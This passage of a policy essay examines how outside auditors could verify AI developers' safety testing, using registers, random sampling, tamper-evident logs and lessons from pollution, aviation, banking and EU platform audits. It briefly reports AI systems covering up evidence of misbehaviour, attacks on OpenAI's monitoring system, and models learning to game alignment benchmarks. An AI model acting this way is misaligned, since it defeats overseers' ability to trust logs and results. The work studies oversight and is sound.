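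Regulators could require minimum tests, such as measuring sycophancy and distress for every major update. Companies would then have to look for the harms on the list. But if Sattizahn's account is accurate, a company can design a study to find as little as possible, so the rule would have to specify the size and quality of the test. For example, if a harm affected 0.15% of users, an A/B test with 5,000 people in each group would miss a doubling of it about two times in three. Any list will also leave out problems nobody has thought of yet.

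Legal protection would lower C instead. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives investigators information they would otherwise not see. A law could similarly limit the use of a developer's test results in lawsuits. But broad protection would help companies that knew about a danger and did nothing. For example, the states might have had little case against Meta without its internal research.

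A narrower rule seems more defensible. It could protect a result only if the company had registered the test in advance, promptly reported the result to a regulator and started to fix the problem. Nobody has tried this with an AI developer, and courts would have to decide what counted as a real attempt at a fix. Even so, it would reward a company for looking for problems, which current law mostly doesn't do.

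Meta's August settlement lets an outsider see the evidence without making it public. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, though it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the audits but thought the states would have to keep the reports confidential. Confidentiality should make a bad result less damaging for Meta, but parents probably won't see the data. The settlement also creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online (Scientific American, *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, 2026), so some of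 this research may no longer depend on Meta's willingness to do it.

### A register of every experiment

To catch withheld tests and repeated runs, an auditor needs a complete list of the company's test runs. Clinical trial registries serve this purpose in medicine. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they want to publish it.

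An AI developer's register would work best if the testing software created each entry automatically when a test began, before anyone knew the result. The entry would record the date, the checkpoint, the tasks and the grader. If the company ran the same evaluation ten times and reported only one run, the register would still contain ten entries, and the auditor could ask about the other nine. For A/B tests, each entry would also include the planned size of each group, which an auditor needs in order to check for missing users.

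For important tests, the company would also file a plan in advance naming the main outcome, the number of runs, the stopping date and the score that would block a launch. Staff could still fix a faulty grader and rerun the test, but they would have to report both results and explain the change. Requiring a plan for every small test would be a mistake, because engineers try many things just to see what happens, and they would either stop experimenting or fill in the forms carelessly.

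The auditor must then check that the register is complete. Suppose it leaves out 5% of the company's experiments, and the auditor has an independent log of all of them. The auditor picks experiments at random from the log and looks each one up in the register. The chance that a sample of 59 contains no missing experiments is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The sample size needed for this level of confidence is roughly 3 divided by the fraction missing (the rule of three). If only 1% of experiments were missing, the auditor would need 299 draws.

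The auditor has to pick experiments from the log and check that each one appears in the register. Picking from the register would never reveal an experiment that is missing from it. The company also shouldn't know in advance which experiments the auditor will pick, or it could add the missing entries before the check.

Random sampling can reveal that a company regularly conceals tests, but it is likely to miss a single carefully hidden one. If a company had run 2,000 experiments and concealed three, an auditor would have to check about 1,260 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. It would make more sense to check every experiment on the versions considered for a major launch and sample the rest at random.

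A complete register still wouldn't show whether the tests were realistic. To check that, the auditor could compare the test results with a random sample of deployment logs from the weeks after launch. If a company reported that its agent deleted files without permission in one task in 100,000, but the rate in the logs was one in 5,000, the difference would need an explanation even if every entry in the register was accurate.

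### When the developer controls the log too

The 59-draw calculation assumes that the log is independent. If the developer can edit both the log and the register, it can remove the same experiments from each. Every draw would then match, and checking 59,000 experiments instead of 59 would only make the auditor more confident in a false conclusion. A fairwashed audit with a single interface has the same weakness.

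Records held by someone other than the developer would be a better source. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company has records of the jobs the developer ran, although these may not show what each job was for. A supplier of A/B testing software would know about every test run with its product, but OpenAI bought its supplier. Total computing use can help reveal a secret training run, because training a large model takes so much computing, but a short evaluation takes too little to be noticeable in the total.

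Tamper-evident logs partly solve the problem of selective disclosure. If the developer sent an outsider a hash of the log every hour, it could not later delete a bad result without anyone noticing. But the developer could still run a test on a machine that never wrote to the log. Employees may be the only people who know about such tests, which is another reason to let evaluators speak to them without company representatives present.

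The developer's own AI systems could also tamper with the records. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and advised companies to protect the tools that log their AI systems' actions as critical security infrastructure. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer may therefore give an auditor all its logs in good faith without knowing that they are inaccurate or incomplete.

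### Cotra's case for public evidence

Registers and random draws can show that evidence is complete, but someone still has to interpret it. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders shouldn't leave this to an evaluator's private judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, mainly about the risk that people lose control of AI.

Many people want outside groups to verify AI companies' safety claims or their promises to slow down. Verification requires a precise claim and an agreed way to test it. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk that a powerful model would try to undermine human control are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A company can report a good score on an alignment benchmark, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught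 it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views.

Publication would also help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. Cotra says researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' safety reports for practical ideas, but often find too little detail to copy anything. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster progress, could also take part. If an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, other experts can judge whether its work was competent.

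Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code, and redactions later removed most of the key evidence from its November report on Anthropic. Publishing everything would make some audits worse, because a developer could train its models on the auditor's questions. An auditor can avoid that by publishing its results and a few sample questions while keeping the rest for later tests. The conflict between transparency and legal incentives is harder to resolve, because a company that expects every bad result to become public has more reason not to look for one.

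Cotra's argument is most convincing for broad judgements, such as whether the risk from a model is low. When METR disagreed with Anthropic about why the risk from Anthropic's models was low, outsiders could assess the disagreement only as far as the published evidence allowed. The argument is weaker for narrow factual questions, such as whether an experiment is missing from a register. Everyone agrees on what a gap is, so an auditor can check for gaps in private and then publish the number of draws and the number of gaps without revealing trade secrets.

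## Dependence and capture

An evaluator with complete and accurate records may still judge the company too leniently. Capture, an overseer's drift towards the interests of the company it oversees, can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision.

Money is the most obvious cause. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees may avoid findings that would end the contract. Access can have the same effect on an unpaid evaluator, which can't do its work if the developer shuts it out. Wagner described the Meta election studies, which had this problem, as "independence by permission". People also move between overseers and companies. An examiner who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions.

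An evaluator may also rely on the company's own tools and definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" with no way to measure severity. The scores cover only the written policies, not the companies' practices. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed a policy with such vague thresholds will rarely be able to show that it didn't.

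### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) presents the strongest experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors, from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the state pollution board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

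These safeguards didn't work well. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. So some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

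- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left the average fee unchanged.

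Under the old system, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The old audits were especially poor for particulates (soot and dust). According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of the plants broke the particulate limit, but the standard audits caught only 7%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from better auditors.

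Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern matches the penalties. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that were likely to be penalised.

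Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody rechecked the readings.

Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the on-site rechecks, which the board had approved in 2012, had still not started. Two other states considered similar reforms but changed nothing. The trial shows that the full package worked for two years, but it does not show that random assignment and fixed fees work as well without the rechecks.

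### A field with few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the trial's first year. Anthropic and OpenAI have named five embedded evaluators between them, and METR works with both companies. If a third party drew names from a list that short, each developer would soon know everyone on it and could try to stay on good terms with them all. Duflo and colleagues note that a small market can also help, because each auditor's reputation matters more. They add that recent US financial history suggests reputation isn't reliable without a regulator.

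Random rechecks also deter less when there are few audits. With one in five audits rechecked, an auditor in Gujarat who made up the readings for ten plants had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked again (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that made up both of its assessments in a year would face only a 36% chance. An overseer of AI evaluators should therefore recheck every important assessment.

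Deciding what the recheck should measure is harder. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings, but two that estimate the risk of a model deceiving its developer may disagree widely, even if both are honest. A regulator therefore couldn't pay teams for accurate risk estimates without knowing the right answer.

A regulator could get around this by planting problems for evaluators to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist Rahman in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, a regulator could give evaluators a model trained to misbehave in a known way, or hide invented incidents in a set of logs, and accredit evaluators based on what they find. This would test their skill and honesty only on problems that somebody had already imagined.

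The Gujarat method should work best for narrow questions, such as whether an evaluator reproduced a stored score correctly or counted the serious flags honestly. It also needs an authority that will act on bad results, because more accurate reports might change very little if the developer faces no penalty.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration relies on Boeing's own employees to do some safety checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft and the factory well, and the agency can use its inspectors elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reports that after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, critics in Congress said managers had put undue pressure on these employees to approve work.

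According to the FAA, an expert panel examined the arrangement using more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and over 250 interviews. Boeing had by then restructured the unit. A summary from Patient Safety Learning (2024) says the change had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. Boeing said it strictly prohibited retaliation. The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled some of these employees' findings, so an employee who stood up to Boeing couldn't always count on the regulator's support. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed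 with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

More recent evidence favours Boeing. The FAA took over the final checks on new 737 Max planes in 2019 and on new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing did the checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that their findings were similar and that the FAA returned the checks to Boeing in July 2026.

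This is decent evidence that a company's staff can carry out familiar checks honestly while a regulator compares the results. But Boeing knew which side was inspecting each week, and the two sides checked different planes. The FAA could have run a stronger test by rechecking a random sample of the planes Boeing had approved. These checks also concern whether each finished plane is fit to fly as designed, whereas investigators blamed the crashes on new software in the design. In AI, a developer's staff might similarly be trustworthy about whether the company ran the agreed tests, but much less trustworthy about whether those were the right tests.

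### Examiners inside banks

Bank examiners are a closer comparison for embedded evaluators, because they work for the regulator but may spend years at one bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

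In 2012, the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

Statistical studies are more encouraging about close supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) looked at the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention than similar banks elsewhere. Their loans were less risky, and they didn't grow more slowly. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studied a regulator that lost much of its local staff when it moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. The savings institutions it oversaw then took more risks.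 Neither study isolates the effect of placing examiners inside banks, but both suggest that having imperfect examiners is much better than having none.

Evidence on the revolving door also suggests that it does less harm than one might expect. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more staff left regulators for banks when enforcement was heavy. If examiners won jobs by being lenient, one would expect the opposite. Banks may instead want people who understand strict rules.

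*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state regulators who took turns examining the same banks. The federal regulators downgraded banks about twice as often. State regulators seemed to be more lenient because they worried about the local economy and, to some extent, because they lacked resources. There was no sign that hopes of a bank job explained their leniency. A public authority can therefore favour a company even when no one's career depends on it. A government that wants its own country's AI developers to win might favour them too.

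### Audits that platforms buy

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. OpenAI will have to do so for ChatGPT's search service. The company chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, but the rules are stricter:

- The fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and must not do so in the following year.
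- The same auditor can't stay for more than ten years in a row.
- The company must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, and publish the report with confidential information removed.

The first reports came out in late 2024 and included negative conclusions, so some auditors were willing to criticise a paying client. But the Act doesn't provide for anyone to recheck a random sample of their work, and a company can choose a more lenient firm the following year. An audit firm can also keep selling the company services unrelated to the audit, and the large accounting firms that carried out most of the first audits sell many other services.

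The companies also influence the standard they are audited against. Many of the Act's duties are broad, such as reducing risks by reasonable and effective measures. The European Commission's detailed rules require a company to give its auditor any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject those benchmarks, but it then has to defend a different standard to the company that pays it.

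### Accenture, Transluce and Goodfire

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation, or at least $200 million a year on average. Either company's annual investment could pay for 40 of the most demanding audits at $5 million a year each, which is within the rough range that Brundage and colleagues give. The $1 billion is investment in capacity, not the fee that Anthropic pays Accenture.

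Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code than Accenture. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic said the two companies were forming a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The companies also planned to jointly invest in a Claude centre inside Accenture. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its sales. This conflict would remain even if a pooled fund paid for every evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which bar other significant business between evaluator and developer, would presumably rule Accenture out.

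Accenture knows how large organisations use AI, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It is also big enough to survive losing any one client, which a small evaluator might not be. These are good reasons to hire Accenture as one evaluator among several, but not to treat its approval as independent confirmation that Claude is safe.

Transluce has avoided the problem of fees by refusing payment from OpenAI. It still depends on the company for access, computing power and any further work there. Somebody else has to pay its staff, so refusing fees may work for a few nonprofits with generous donors but not for a whole industry.

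An evaluator's owners may also stand to gain if the company it assesses wants to buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but the possibility of such an offer gives any startup a reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses.

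METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report included serious criticism, and it is the best evidence that depending on a developer for access doesn't have to silence an evaluator. Another evaluator in METR's position might leave things out, and readers couldn't know what.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

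The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that invites outsiders needs rules about what its staff may share, and well-meaning employees can break them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished someone for the kind of conversation that outside evaluation depends on. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff may now be more careful about what they tell METR. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the rule it applied and saying clearly what its employees are free to discuss.

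OpenAI named METR as an embedded evaluator five weeks later, so it had not cut METR off. Neither Korbak, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, nor Balesni, formerly of Apollo Research, seems to have become too deferential to OpenAI after joining it. This complicates the usual worry about evaluators who go to work for developers.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would help with | Relevant evidence | Main weakness |
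|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Dependence on fees | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | Leaves other business ties and the need for access |
| Assignment by a third party | Companies choosing lenient evaluators | Part of the same package | Few qualified evaluators |
| Rotation | Overfamiliarity | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | New evaluators need time to learn a company's systems |
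| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job at the company | Weak evidence that such hopes made bank regulators lenient | Shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Several evaluators at once | Leniency or error by one of them | Federal and state bank regulators reached different verdicts | All may fear losing the same access |
| Protection from retaliation | Fear of losing work, pay or access | Boeing's restructuring helped but did not end the problem | The reason for a dismissal or lost contract is hard to prove |

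Pooled funding should be combined with third-party assignment, because a developer that picked its own evaluator could still shop for a lenient one even if a fund paid the fees. For AI, each large developer could pay a levy, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and an evaluator would similarly need time to learn a developer's training systems. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. That body would also be well suited to run the rechecks that Gujarat never introduced statewide.

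Using several evaluators helps only if they don't all have the same reason to be lenient. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of playing down a serious problem. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do so is under 3%. If all three would play it down for the same reason, such as fear of losing access, the chance stays near 30%. It would therefore be sensible to include an evaluator that needs little from the developer, such as a government institute with a legal right to enter.

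Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI developers and the organizations that assess them. A strict version would exclude people like METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, and AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, who both used to work at OpenAI. A rule that stopped people from assessing a recent employer for a year or two would address the clearest conflicts of interest without keeping them out of the field.

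Protection from retaliation has to cover the developer's staff as well as the evaluators. California's frontier AI law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list, so an employee who reported the same danger to METR might not be protected under that law.
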